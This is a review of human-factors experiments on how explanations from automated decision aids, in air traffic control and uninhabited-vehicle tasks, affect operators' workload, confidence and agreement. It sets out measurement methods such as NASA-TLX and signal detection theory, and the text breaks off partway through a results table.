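# How explanations of automated recommendations affect workload, confidence and agreement: a review of human-automation studies

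## Explanations of automated recommendations and the three outcomes studied

An automated recommendation is an action or judgement that a system proposes and a person may accept or reject. Route planners, diagnostic software and military planning tools all produce them. Many of these systems also give an explanation, which is information about how or why they reached the recommendation. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, run experiments on how explanations affect the people who receive them. They repeatedly measure three outcomes, which are workload (how hard the work feels), how confident people are in their decisions, and how often they agree with the recommendation.

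Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are converging, and a software aid advises the air traffic controller to turn one of them right, to heading 120. The simplest display shows only the new heading. A second adds a diagram around the aircraft that marks in red the headings that lead to a conflict, so the controller can see that 120 is clear and how wide the clear range is. A third also includes a written explanation that the right turn passes behind the other aircraft and adds less distance than a left turn. All three displays give the same recommendation, but each gives the controller more to read and more to check the advice against than the one before.

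*Solution space path planning* (2026) describes one such diagram, the "solution space diagram", which marks conflict zones in red by heading and speed. The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre put a related display into use in 2024. Westin, Borst and colleagues tested similar displays in an experiment with controllers in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (2022).

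### Content, format, amount and timing

Papers on the subject speak of "types" of explanation, and the word covers four separate things: what an explanation says (its content), the form in which it arrives (its format, or modality), how much of it there is, and when it appears. Content has the most varieties. Applied to the converging aircraft, the common ones look like this:

| Content type | What the user learns | Example |
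|---|---|---|
| Inputs that mattered | Which data weighed most in the recommendation | "Main factors: closing speed and the other aircraft's track." |
| Contrast with an alternative | Why this option and not another | "A left turn also avoids the conflict but adds four miles." |
| Counterfactual | What change in the situation would change the advice | "With the other aircraft 2,000 feet higher, no turn would be necessary." |
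| Projected outcome | What will follow if the user accepts | "The aircraft will pass seven miles apart." |
| System-stated confidence | The system's own estimate of how likely it is to be right | "Confidence in this advice: 85%." |

Contrasts and counterfactuals are easy to confuse. A contrast compares two options in the same situation, while a counterfactual describes whether the advice would change if the situation were different. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suggests that an explanation might also include the system's goal, how it balanced economy against risk, or the source of its data. The data source matters in a cockpit where two pilots may be looking at weather information from different sources.

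The same content can come in different formats. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) lists graphs, images, text and speech. A system can also answer questions in conversation. Designers often combine formats. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes an experiment on supervising unmanned vehicles in which the aid showed its reasoning both in a text box and as a "sprocket", a wheel whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage.

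EASA's guidance describes a trade-off in how much detail an explanation should give. A detailed explanation may produce the best understanding but require significant mental effort, while a terse one may leave the user without enough information. The right amount depends on the user and the situation. A novice may need details that an expert finds superfluous, and a user who distrusts the system may want more detail, but a long explanation loses its value in an emergency if nobody has time to absorb it.

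An explanation can come before, during or after the system's action, or only when the user asks for it. EASA says, for example, that if an aid is going to lower an aircraft's undercarriage, the crew should know beforehand because the change affects how the aircraft performs. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation. It also counts what users learned in training as "latent" explainability, which lets them work out the system's reasons for themselves. This complicates research because a volunteer with a few minutes' practice brings much less of this knowledge to an experiment than a professional does.

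These four things are hard to change separately. Moving from the bare heading to the diagram changes the content and format and increases the amount of information, so if controllers then accept the turn more often, any of the three could be the cause. The comparison display matters as well. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of two displays with 11 experienced controllers and 10 trainees. The "black box" display, which served as the "no explanation" condition, already gave much more than a bare heading. It showed the proposed tracks, the smallest distance between the aircraft and the instructions to give, in order. The explained version added a heatmap of the other trajectories the algorithm had explored, both good and bad. A controller could see from it, for instance, that one aircraft might hold its course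 while two others had to turn left.

### Transparency and explainability

Cartocci and colleagues distinguish transparency from explainability, which many papers treat as the same thing. They call a system transparent if a person can inspect its workings directly, as with written rules or a decision tree. Explainability concerns the methods and displays that give users reasons for an output when the workings are opaque. Either can exist without the other. A diagram of a neural network's architecture does not help a controller understand why an aircraft should turn, and a manufacturer can summarise a decision clearly while keeping the algorithm secret.

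In human-factors research, transparency usually means the operator's awareness of what an autonomous system is doing, why, and what it intends to do. Bhaskara's review, written for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes it this way. This awareness depends on the display, so experimenters can raise or lower transparency in steps without changing the algorithm.

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, with an appropriate level of detail and timing. It uses "explanation" to mean the information itself. The definition therefore covers content, amount and timing, while a separate objective covers format by saying that explanations should be clear and unambiguous. EASA also distinguishes the detailed view of a system's inner workings that engineers and accident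 investigators need from what pilots and controllers need while they work.

For those users, EASA proposes treating an explanation as relevant if they can use it to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. This standard is demanding because a user may find an explanation clear and like it, yet be no better at spotting a bad recommendation.

EASA's 2024 document is guidance issued in anticipation of future rules. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue, which extends the guidance to more autonomous systems, and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

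### The three levels of the SAT model

Experimenters who want to vary transparency in steps need some way to decide what each step contains. The best-known scheme in this field is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out in a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. An "agent" here is a robot or program that acts with some independence. The model borrows from the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, understands what it means, and projects what will happen next. Chen and colleagues applied that sequence to the operator's awareness of the machine:

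- Level 1 covers the agent's goals, current state and proposed action: turn right to heading 120 to resolve the conflict.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including constraints and trade-offs: the right turn passes behind the other aircraft, and a left turn would be longer.
- Level 3 covers projected outcomes and how uncertain they are: the aircraft should pass seven miles apart, though strong winds could reduce that.

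Three of the five experiments in Bhaskara's review used the model to define their displays. In practice the levels are cumulative, so a participant at a high level also sees everything from the lower levels, and the amount of information increases as the content changes. Laboratories also use the labels differently. In one pair of experiments, participants guided a convoy with an aid that recommended route changes. The lowest level showed only the recommendation, the middle level added a reason (dense fog in the area), and the highest added the age of the fog report, so "high transparency" there involved no projection. Other experimenters took uncertainty out of Level 3 and made it a fourth level.

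The model's creators, Chen and colleagues, accepted that some displays could leave out levels. Bhaskara notes that they thought an operator short of time might need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) presented a later version of the model, in which transparency runs both ways between human and machine, to suit agents that act more like teammates than tools.

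### Workload

Workload is the mental effort a task demands of a person. Researchers measure it using ratings, performance on a second task or bodily signals. Workload matters for safety because attention is limited. Cartocci and colleagues link excessive load in air traffic control to poorer situational awareness, slower reactions and more errors.

Explanations may reduce workload by saving the controller some checking. A conscientious controller who sees only "heading 120" has to work out the conflict again by extending both tracks, imagining the turn and looking for other aircraft in the way. The red zones show much of this on the screen. But the controller must also read the explanation, often while other aircraft need attention, and a sentence takes longer to read than a number.

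Which effect is larger probably depends on how much checking the person would otherwise have done. Cartocci and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations were most valuable to controllers when the advice clashed with their own judgement or when they had to document a decision. When the advice matched what they expected, an explanation was often unnecessary and could add to their workload.

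A fall in workload is also ambiguous. The controller may have checked the advice faster, which is desirable, or may have stopped checking it, and effort ratings look the same in both cases.

### Confidence

Self-confidence is a person's belief in their own ability to do the task without the aid. Decision confidence is how sure the person is that one decision is right. Both differ from system-stated confidence, the estimate the machine attaches to its own advice. EASA wants AI systems to compute such an estimate and include it in explanations as the situation requires.

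Confidence affects what people do next. A controller who is sure of a turn issues the instruction and moves on to other traffic, while one who is unsure looks again, asks a colleague or waits. An overconfident controller may stop looking for errors too early, and one who doubts a sound decision may lose time while the aircraft converge. Self-confidence also affects reliance, because people tend to rely on an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves.

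Explanations could give users a basis for their confidence. A controller can see from the diagram whether heading 120 lies in the middle of a wide safe sector or at the edge of a narrow one, and can be more or less confident accordingly. Confidence should rise when the advice is sound and fall when it is not, so an average increase across all decisions is not obviously an improvement. Similarly, an explanation that warns of a malfunction should not increase the user's trust in the system and, according to EASA's guidance, will not.

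A diagram may falsely reassure the controller because it usually comes from the same data as the recommendation. If an aircraft is missing from those data, the diagram will show a sector as clear when it is not, and the two displays will agree because they share the same error. A well-phrased sentence carries a similar risk, because it can make a decision feel reasoned even when the reasoning is poor.

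### Agreement, reliance and automation bias

Agreement, or decision alignment, is the share of a person's final decisions that match the recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. It is easy to count but is a poor guide to safety on its own. If an aid is right 80 times in 100, a controller who accepts every recommendation has 100% agreement but follows 20 wrong recommendations, while one who accepts only the right ones has 80% agreement and avoids all 20 errors.

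Safety depends on appropriate reliance, which means accepting recommendations that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong ones, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. EASA's glossary defines over-reliance more loosely, as relying on a system "excessively", without specifying how much is excessive. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that operators may over-trust or under-trust a system's output, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Under-reliance attracts less attention, perhaps because it leaves no dramatic accident to investigate, but a controller who rejects sound advice loses the protection the aid was meant to provide.

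Automation bias is one common account of why people over-rely on automated systems. It is a tendency to favour the system's suggestions and ignore contrary information, even when that information is correct. Psychologists attribute it partly to a preference for making decisions with the least effort, and partly to a belief that the machine's analysis is better than one's own. People also make less effort when they share a task, whether with a machine or a colleague. The result can be errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong instruction, or errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a 2005 simulation, experienced controllers used a device that identified conflicts several minutes ahead. When it failed near the end of the session, considerably fewer of them detected the conflict than when they handled the traffic manually.

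An explanation can do little about omissions of that kind, because an aid that misses the problem gives neither a recommendation nor an explanation. An explanation can affect errors of commission, though there are arguments that it reduces them and arguments that it increases them. It may reduce them by exposing a mistake. The convoy commander who learns that the fog report is an hour old has reason to wonder whether the fog has lifted, and a controller who reads that the aid chose a turn to save distance can object that a storm lies that way.

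However, explanations can also persuade people to accept bad advice, because bad advice can be given plausible reasons. Someone who would have hesitated over a bare instruction may accept it when it comes with a sensible-sounding reason. Someone inclined to save effort may even take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system has already done the checking. Agreement may therefore rise because people recognise good advice more often, because they accept bad advice more readily, or both. An experiment can separate these effects only if some of its recommendations are wrong.

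## How workload, confidence and agreement are measured

Agreement is the easiest of the three outcomes to measure, because a computer can log whether each decision matched the recommendation. Workload and confidence are harder to measure because nobody can observe them directly, and the choice of measure can change an experiment's apparent results.

### Workload ratings

The most widely used workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Hart and Staveland (1988) developed it from the results of 16 experiments, as described in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*. Respondents give six ratings from 0 to 100. The ratings below are an invented example for an air traffic controller who has just finished a session with an automated aid.

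| Subscale | What it asks | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and perceiving did the task require? | 70 | 5 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity did it require? | 10 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure did you feel? | 60 | 4 |
| Performance | How successful do you think you were? (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 30 | 2 |
| Effort | How hard did you have to work? | 65 | 3 |
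| Frustration | How insecure, irritated or stressed did you feel? | 35 | 1 |

The weights come from a separate step, described in NASA's manual, in which the person goes through all 15 pairs of subscales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload of the task. A subscale's weight is the number of times the person picked it. Multiplying each rating by its weight, adding the results and dividing by 15 gives the weighted score, which here is 880 ÷ 15, or about 59. Many researchers skip the pairs and average the six ratings, a method called Raw TLX, which gives this controller a score of 45.

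The gap between 59 and 45 is not a problem if an experiment uses one method throughout. But the two methods can also give different results for a change in workload. Suppose an explanation raises mental demand by 10 points because it gives the controller more to read, and lowers frustration by 10 because it makes the aid less confusing. The raw score stays at 45, while the weighted score rises by almost three points.

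Neither the weighted nor the raw version is clearly better. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared them, and the raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021), in *Weight watchers*, point out two faults in the weights: no subscale can supply more than a third of the total weight, and anyone who answers the 15 pairs consistently gives one subscale a weight of zero, which removes it from the score. They also argue that a plain average is justified only when the six subscales matter about equally. They probably don't for someone judging recommendations on a screen, where physical demand hardly varies but still makes up a sixth of the raw score. Even so, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, describe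 Raw TLX as the version that researchers now recommend, and recent experiments such as *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), on conversational and graphical decision support, use it.

The performance subscale measures how successful people think they were, which causes a problem in research on explanations. An explanation that makes users feel more successful will lower their workload score, even if they worked just as hard and made just as many mistakes. If a study reports only the total score, readers cannot distinguish this effect from a real reduction in effort, which is a good reason to report the subscales as well.

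A single questionnaire at the end of a session also reduces the whole session to one number. Babaei and colleagues note that nobody knows how far such ratings reflect peak, average or total workload. They cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve, so a 10-point difference in the middle of the scale may not represent the same change in workload as one near the end. Hart warns that an easy or hard task can shift the ratings of the task that follows it. There is no agreed score above which workload is too high.

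Collecting ratings during the task solves some of this. Stein (1985), in *Air Traffic Controller Workload*, tested one such method, the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT), with ten controllers in hour-long simulations at three levels of difficulty. Controllers rate their workload from 1 to 10 at regular intervals. On the original scale, 1 and 2 mean that all tasks are complete, 3 to 5 that there is little chance of error, 6 to 8 that there is some chance, and 9 and 10 that the controller is likely to miss tasks. Fincannon and Ahlstrom (2014), in *Scale Size of the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT)*, reviewed ten studies that used this scale and found an average correlation of 0.85 between the ratings and the number of aircraft.

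Researchers studying explanations have adapted ATWIT to shorter tasks. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked students for a rating after every recommendation and gave them five seconds to answer. With these ratings, researchers can see which recommendations took more effort, and whether wrong ones took more than right ones. But a single number does not show why the work was hard, and answering adds another task. Fincannon and Ahlstrom also note that working controllers tend to use only the low and middle parts of workload scales, presumably because they are used to heavy traffic. This narrower range makes any effect of an explanation harder to detect.

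### Second tasks and bodily signals

A secondary task measures workload without relying on participants' own ratings. While judging recommendations, participants also do something simple, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main task left little attention to spare. Participants can maintain their performance on one task by neglecting the other, so the experimenter needs the results of both.

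The choice of second task matters because attention may not be a single resource. According to the psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, two tasks interfere more when they use the same kind of processing. Babaei and colleagues give the example of a driver, who can listen to directions more easily than read them because driving already occupies the eyes. In an experiment that compared written with spoken explanations, a tone-detection task would probably interfere more with the spoken ones, making them appear more demanding even if both were equally demanding overall.

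Bodily signals are useful because they can be recorded continuously. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and some of its rhythms change with mental effort. Effort also tends to widen the pupils, raise the heart rate and make the intervals between heartbeats more regular. But all these signals also respond to other things, some of which vary with the form of an explanation. Pupils shrink in bright light, so a bright diagram could make them smaller even if it made the task harder. Talking to a conversational aid changes breathing, which alters the heart rhythm. Eye movements during reading produce electrical signals that the EEG electrodes pick up.

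Different measures of workload often give different results. In *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial*, Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues (2014) recorded brain activity, blood flow in the brain, heart activity and eye movements while 150 people supervised simulated unmanned vehicles. Several measures changed with the difficulty of the task, as a workload measure should. The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, and found several factors, each tied to one bodily system, but no general workload factor. In *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*, Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) reached a similar conclusion and advised particular caution when judging an individual operator. However, in *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload*, Tattersall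 and Foord (1996) found that ratings during a task correlated with ratings afterwards and with heart rate variability.

One reason workload measures disagree is that people adapt. A controller with a difficult display may work harder to keep the same standard, so effort ratings rise while performance stays the same. Boredom can also cause a mismatch. Hart notes that watching a screen for rare events looks undemanding but can feel like very hard work. Researchers also disagree on what workload is. Babaei and colleagues cite a review that found 68 definitions, some referring to the demands of the task, others to the person's effort and others to performance. A finding that an explanation "did not increase workload" is therefore best read as applying only to the measure used.

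### Four measures of confidence and trust

Researchers usually measure self-confidence by asking people, before or between blocks of trials, to rate, for example, how well they could do the task alone. They measure decision confidence by asking people after each decision how likely it is to be right. If there are only two options, the scale often runs from 50%, a guess, to 100%.

Experimenters can set a system's stated confidence as they like, whether or not it matches the system's accuracy. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, an aid recommended vehicles for missions and reported being "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which participants learned beforehand meant 90% and 60%. In each block of 100 recommendations, the aid was right in 45 of the 50 highly confident cases and 30 of the 50 somewhat confident ones, so the labels were accurate and participants could benefit from using them.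 By contrast, in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a system that flagged cyberattacks on drones sometimes reported high confidence when it was wrong and low confidence when it was right. The researchers wanted participants to examine the explanations instead of relying on the confidence figure.

Trust is a belief about the aid, and researchers generally measure it with a questionnaire. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) distinguish this reported trust from reliance, which is what people do with the advice, and found only a weak correlation between the two. Reliance also depends on people's self-confidence and on whether they have time to check the advice, so a rise in trust scores is poor evidence of a rise in agreement.

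Calibration compares confidence with accuracy. People are well calibrated if they are right in about 90% of the decisions they are 90% sure of, about 60% of those they are 60% sure of, and so on. Suppose a controller makes 100 decisions with these results:

| Confidence | Decisions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 10 points too confident |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | none |
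| All (average 78%) | 100 | 72 | 72% | 6 points too confident |

The overall figure doesn't show that all the overconfidence lies in the decisions the controller was surest of, which are the ones they are least likely to check. Ratings can also look perfectly calibrated overall without helping anyone find the doubtful decisions. If the controller had said "72%" every time, for example, the gap would be zero. A second check is to compare average confidence in right and wrong decisions. Here the averages are 80% and 73%, so the ratings separate right decisions from wrong ones only a little.

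Experimenters need to record accuracy alongside confidence. If an explanation raises a controller's average confidence from 78% to 83% while accuracy stays at 72%, it has nearly doubled the controller's overconfidence, from 6 to 11 percentage points.

### Agreement, sensitivity and bias

The agreement rate counts right and wrong recommendations together, so researchers split it into two rates. The hit rate (H) is the share of right recommendations that a person accepts. F is the share of wrong recommendations that they accept, and is the usual measure of over-reliance. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that they reject, which equals 1 minus F.

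H and F can rise together just because someone has become more willing to say yes. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates this willingness from the ability to tell right advice from wrong. It assumes that each recommendation gives the person an impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations tend to make a better impression than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap, like two overlapping bell curves. The person accepts any recommendation that seems sound enough to pass some cut-off.

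Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. Bias (c) is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the person accepts wrong advice as often as right advice. A negative c means they lean towards accepting.

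Suppose three operators each receive 100 recommendations, 75 right and 25 wrong. Each decision has only two options, so rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to the right decision.

| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 75) | 64 | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 25) | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Agreement rate | 71% | 75% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 86% | 84% |
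| Hit rate | 85% | 91% | 96% |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 72% | 48% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.63 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.37 | −0.90 |

For operator A, H is 64 ÷ 75, or 0.853, and F is 7 ÷ 25, or 0.28. The corresponding z values are 1.05 and −0.58, which give a d′ of 1.63 and a c of −0.23.

Suppose that, compared with having no explanations, one kind of explanation leads a typical operator to accept four more right recommendations and no more wrong ones. A second kind leads the operator to accept eight more right ones but also six more wrong ones, and hardly improves the operator's ability to tell them apart. An experiment that recorded only agreement would rank the second explanation first, although it adds only two correct decisions and the first adds four.

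Comparing the agreement rate with the aid's reliability also does not show how often a person rejects right recommendations or accepts wrong ones. B agrees with 75% of the recommendations of an aid that is right 75% of the time, but rejects seven right recommendations and accepts seven wrong ones. The two percentages match because these errors cancel out in the total.

The number of correct decisions is a better measure, but it can also rise without any improvement in judgement. C makes two more correct decisions than A, mostly by accepting more recommendations, both right and wrong. This raises the total because three-quarters of the recommendations are right, so someone who accepted all of them without looking would be right 75 times in 100.

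Whether C's approach is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In air traffic control, accepting a wrong turn could bring two aircraft too close together, while rejecting a right one may only add a few miles. If accepting wrong advice is ten times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the three operators' errors add up to 81, 77 and 133 units of harm, and C is by far the worst. When the advice is a warning that a scan may show a tumour, rejecting a right warning could be disastrous, while accepting a wrong one means another scan. With the ratio reversed, the totals are 117, 77 and 43, and C is the best.

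The same reasoning gives the best bias for an operator with a given sensitivity:

best c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[(25 × cost of accepting wrong advice) ÷ (75 × cost of rejecting right advice)]

If the two errors are equally bad, the best c for operator C is about −0.65. A negative c is therefore not automatically a sign of automation bias, because operators should lean toward accepting advice from an aid that is usually right. C, at −0.90, accepts advice slightly too readily, while A, at −0.23, does not accept it readily enough. If accepting wrong advice is three times as bad as rejecting correct advice, the fraction equals 1, its logarithm is 0, and the best c is 0.

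Two details of the calculation affect published figures. First, z has no finite value for a rate of 0 or 1, so the hit rate of a participant who accepts every right recommendation has to be adjusted. Tatasciore and colleagues used a common adjustment, which replaces 0 with 0.5/*n* and 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, where *n* is the number of right recommendations for the hit rate and wrong recommendations for the correct rejection rate. Second, researchers normally calculate d′ for each participant and then average the results, which gives a different value from calculating d′ from the average hit and correct rejection rates.

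### Changes of mind

An agreement rate includes cases where the person would have made the same decision without the aid. To isolate the effect of the advice, some experimenters ask for one decision before showing the recommendation and another afterwards. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the recommended option.

Whether switching to the advice is good depends on whether the person or the advice was right. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures that separate these cases. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the advice, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where they were right at first and the advice was wrong. Both range from 0 to 1, and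 an ideal user scores 1 on each.

Suppose the three operators would have made the same decisions without the aid, with 20 mistakes that correct advice could fix and 20 correct answers that wrong advice could change. Suppose also that none of them changes a first answer that the aid supports.

| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (of 20) | 9 | 13 | 17 |
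| Switched to wrong advice (of 20) | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| RAIR | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| RSR | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

These measures show the trade-off more clearly than hit rates because they leave out the easy cases in which person and aid agreed from the start, but they also depend on far fewer decisions. Nguyen and colleagues, who used both, gave each participant 20 alerts, and the system got six of them wrong. A participant who first answered three of those six correctly could only have an RSR of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and one who first got all six wrong would have no RSR. Asking for a first decision may also change how people treat the advice.

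### Comparing the same people or different groups

An experimenter can show the same people both displays, or show each display to a different group. The first design, called within-participants, suits workload ratings particularly well because people use rating scales differently. One person may give a rating of 40 to the same workload that another rates 60, but each person's own two scores remain comparable.

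The first display a participant uses can affect their results on the second, because participants get better with practice, become tired or settle on an opinion of the aid. Researchers usually counterbalance the order, so that half the participants start with one display and half with the other. Stein counterbalanced the order of his three traffic levels, and Tatasciore and colleagues did the same with two levels of transparency.

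Counterbalancing the order of conditions spreads practice and fatigue evenly, but it does not correct for carryover that occurs in only one order. Participants who start with explanations may learn how the aid reaches its recommendations and what it tends to miss, and can use that knowledge after the explanations are removed, while those who start without explanations have no similar knowledge to carry over. The measured benefit of explanations will then be too small. Comparing only the first blocks is a useful check, though it discards half the data.

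Separate groups avoid this problem but need more participants, and one group may be more skilled by chance. Tatasciore and colleagues used separate groups to study system-stated confidence. They first compared the groups on practice trials without the aid and found no significant differences. They also gave sets of four participants the same missions in the same order, so that a run of difficult missions could not disadvantage one group.

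### The aid's errors

Experimental aids make a lot of mistakes. The aid was right in 75% of cases in Tatasciore and colleagues' study, in 14 of 20 in Nguyen and colleagues' and in 11 of 15 in Spillner and colleagues'. One reason is that experimenters need enough wrong recommendations to measure how people respond to them. The other is that if the aid is far better than its users, they do best to accept everything, so an explanation can add little. Spillner and colleagues chose a task on which people in a trial run were right about 70% of the time, close to the aid's 73%.

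The drawback is that participants meet an error every few minutes and may become suspicious, while an operator whose aid fails twice a year has little reason to be. Laboratory studies could therefore underestimate over-reliance on very reliable systems. What participants know about the errors also matters. Tatasciore and colleagues warned participants that the aid was only "reasonably reliable" and told them after each mission whether the aid had been right. Spillner and colleagues gave no feedback, to avoid influencing trust.

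Whether the explanation exposes the aid's errors is an even more important choice. In Tatasciore and colleagues' task, the aid erred by missing a relevant condition, such as rain on a vehicle's route, or by miscalculating its effect. The more transparent display showed which conditions the aid had considered and the values it had used, so a careful participant could find the mistake by comparing them with the map. The researchers also added harmless mistakes to a tenth of the trials with correct recommendations, so that participants could not rely on rejecting the advice whenever they found a discrepancy.

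Spillner and colleagues, by contrast, tested an aid that predicted whether students would graduate or drop out, and a set of rules selected the three facts about each student that best supported the prediction, even when it was wrong. Participants could catch an error only by looking at the rest of the student's data. Both designs are realistic, since some explanations in practice reveal a system's mistakes and others conceal them. But we can infer little about one design from results on the other, and a study is hard to interpret if it does not describe how the aid's errors appeared in the explanations.

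### Controls, training and sample size

A study needs a control group that gets no explanation to show that an explanation changed anything. Nguyen and colleagues' control group, for instance, saw only the system's verdict. This comparison measures the combined effect of everything the explanation adds, including more text, more time spent on each case and the impression that the system is thorough.

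An empty explanation helps to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having any explanation at all. It has the form of an explanation but gives no reason, such as "The system recommends heading 120 because its analysis identified this as the best heading." If users accept the advice as often with this sentence as with a real explanation, the content is probably not what persuaded them. It is also useful to include a group with no aid. Without this group, a study can show that explained advice led to better decisions than unexplained advice, but not that either was better than working alone.

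Training especially affects workload, because any unfamiliar display is tiring at first. Stein's controllers, who had between 4 and 18 years' experience, practised for at least six hours before he collected data. Tatasciore and colleagues' students had a 20-minute presentation and 20 practice missions in a two-hour session. Nguyen and colleagues gave a short tutorial and one practice trial. With so little practice, a complicated explanation may seem more burdensome than it would after a month of use. Short studies may also overstate the benefits of explanations, because people who read them carefully for an hour in a laboratory may ignore them after a month at work.

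Sample size determines which effects a study can detect. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is that each needs about 16 ÷ *d*² people, where *d* is the expected difference in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. A medium-sized difference of half a standard deviation needs about 64 people per group. Spillner and colleagues had about 75 participants in each of four groups, 300 in total. Nguyen and colleagues had 19 in each of three groups, so they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more between any two. A within-participants study needs far fewer people, about 34 in total for a medium-sized difference if each person's two scores correlate at 0.5. This is one reason studies with professional controllers, who are difficult to recruit, tend to use that design.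 Unreliable measures increase the number of people needed, as Fincannon and Ahlstrom point out.

In small studies, "no significant effect" on workload often means only that the study was too small to detect a moderate effect. Testing many outcomes raises the risk of a false positive. If an explanation has no effect and a study tests eight independent outcomes at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one will appear significant is about one in three.

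The number of recommendations each person sees also matters, especially the number of wrong ones. Each decision moves a participant's correct rejection rate by 4 percentage points when there are 25 wrong recommendations, but by 25 points when there are only four, as in Spillner and colleagues' study. Over-reliance is measured only from these cases, so a study with hundreds of participants and thousands of decisions can still measure it from only a few different mistakes by the aid.

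## Experiments that vary how much the system explains

A direct way to study explanations is to keep the recommendations the same and change how much of the system's reasoning the screen shows. Researchers have often done this with simulated uninhabited vehicles, such as drones. Much of the evidence comes from one group at the University of Western Australia, which has repeatedly run versions of the same task.

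### The uninhabited-vehicle task

In the version that Tatasciore and colleagues used in 2024, the participant decides which of two vehicles to send to a search area. Each mission works like this:

1. A map shows the search area, the two vehicles and their routes. Each vehicle has three scores, for travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover it. Lower is better for all three.
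2. A panel gives the importance of each score for this mission, such as 80%, 10% and 10%.
3. Four symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain. Between one and three of them lie on a vehicle's route and change one of its scores. The participant can ignore the rest.
4. The aid, called the Recommender, labels one vehicle Plan A, which is its recommendation, and the other Plan B.
5. The participant has 25 seconds to accept the recommendation by choosing Plan A or reject it by choosing Plan B.

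Suppose travel time counts for 80%. A drone needs 20 minutes and a ground vehicle needs 26, but a storm on the drone's route adds 10 minutes, so the ground vehicle is the better choice. If the aid doesn't account for the storm, it will recommend the drone.

The low-transparency display adds only a table with a row for each score, with taller rows for more important scores. The participant can see how important each score is to the aid's rating, but none of the aid's calculations. The high-transparency display also marks which vehicle the aid rates "better" and "poorer" on each score, and adds three bar charts. Each bar shows the aid's final figure for a vehicle. Symbols above the bar show the conditions the aid factored in and the amounts it added or subtracted. The bar for the vehicle the aid rates better has a green border. The low-transparency display corresponds roughly to the first SAT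 level, and the high-transparency display to all three levels together.

In the storm example, the high-transparency display would show the drone's travel time as 20 minutes, with a green border and no storm symbol. A participant who checked only the borders and not the map would see apparently good reasons to choose the wrong vehicle.

### Low and high transparency compared

The participants were 131 students with an average age of 20. Each completed 200 missions, 100 with each display, and the aid was right on 75% of them. For 67 of the students, the aid also stated its confidence in each recommendation. The averages were:

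| | Low, no stated confidence | High, no stated confidence | Low, stated confidence | High, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 85% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.83 | 2.13 |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.39 |
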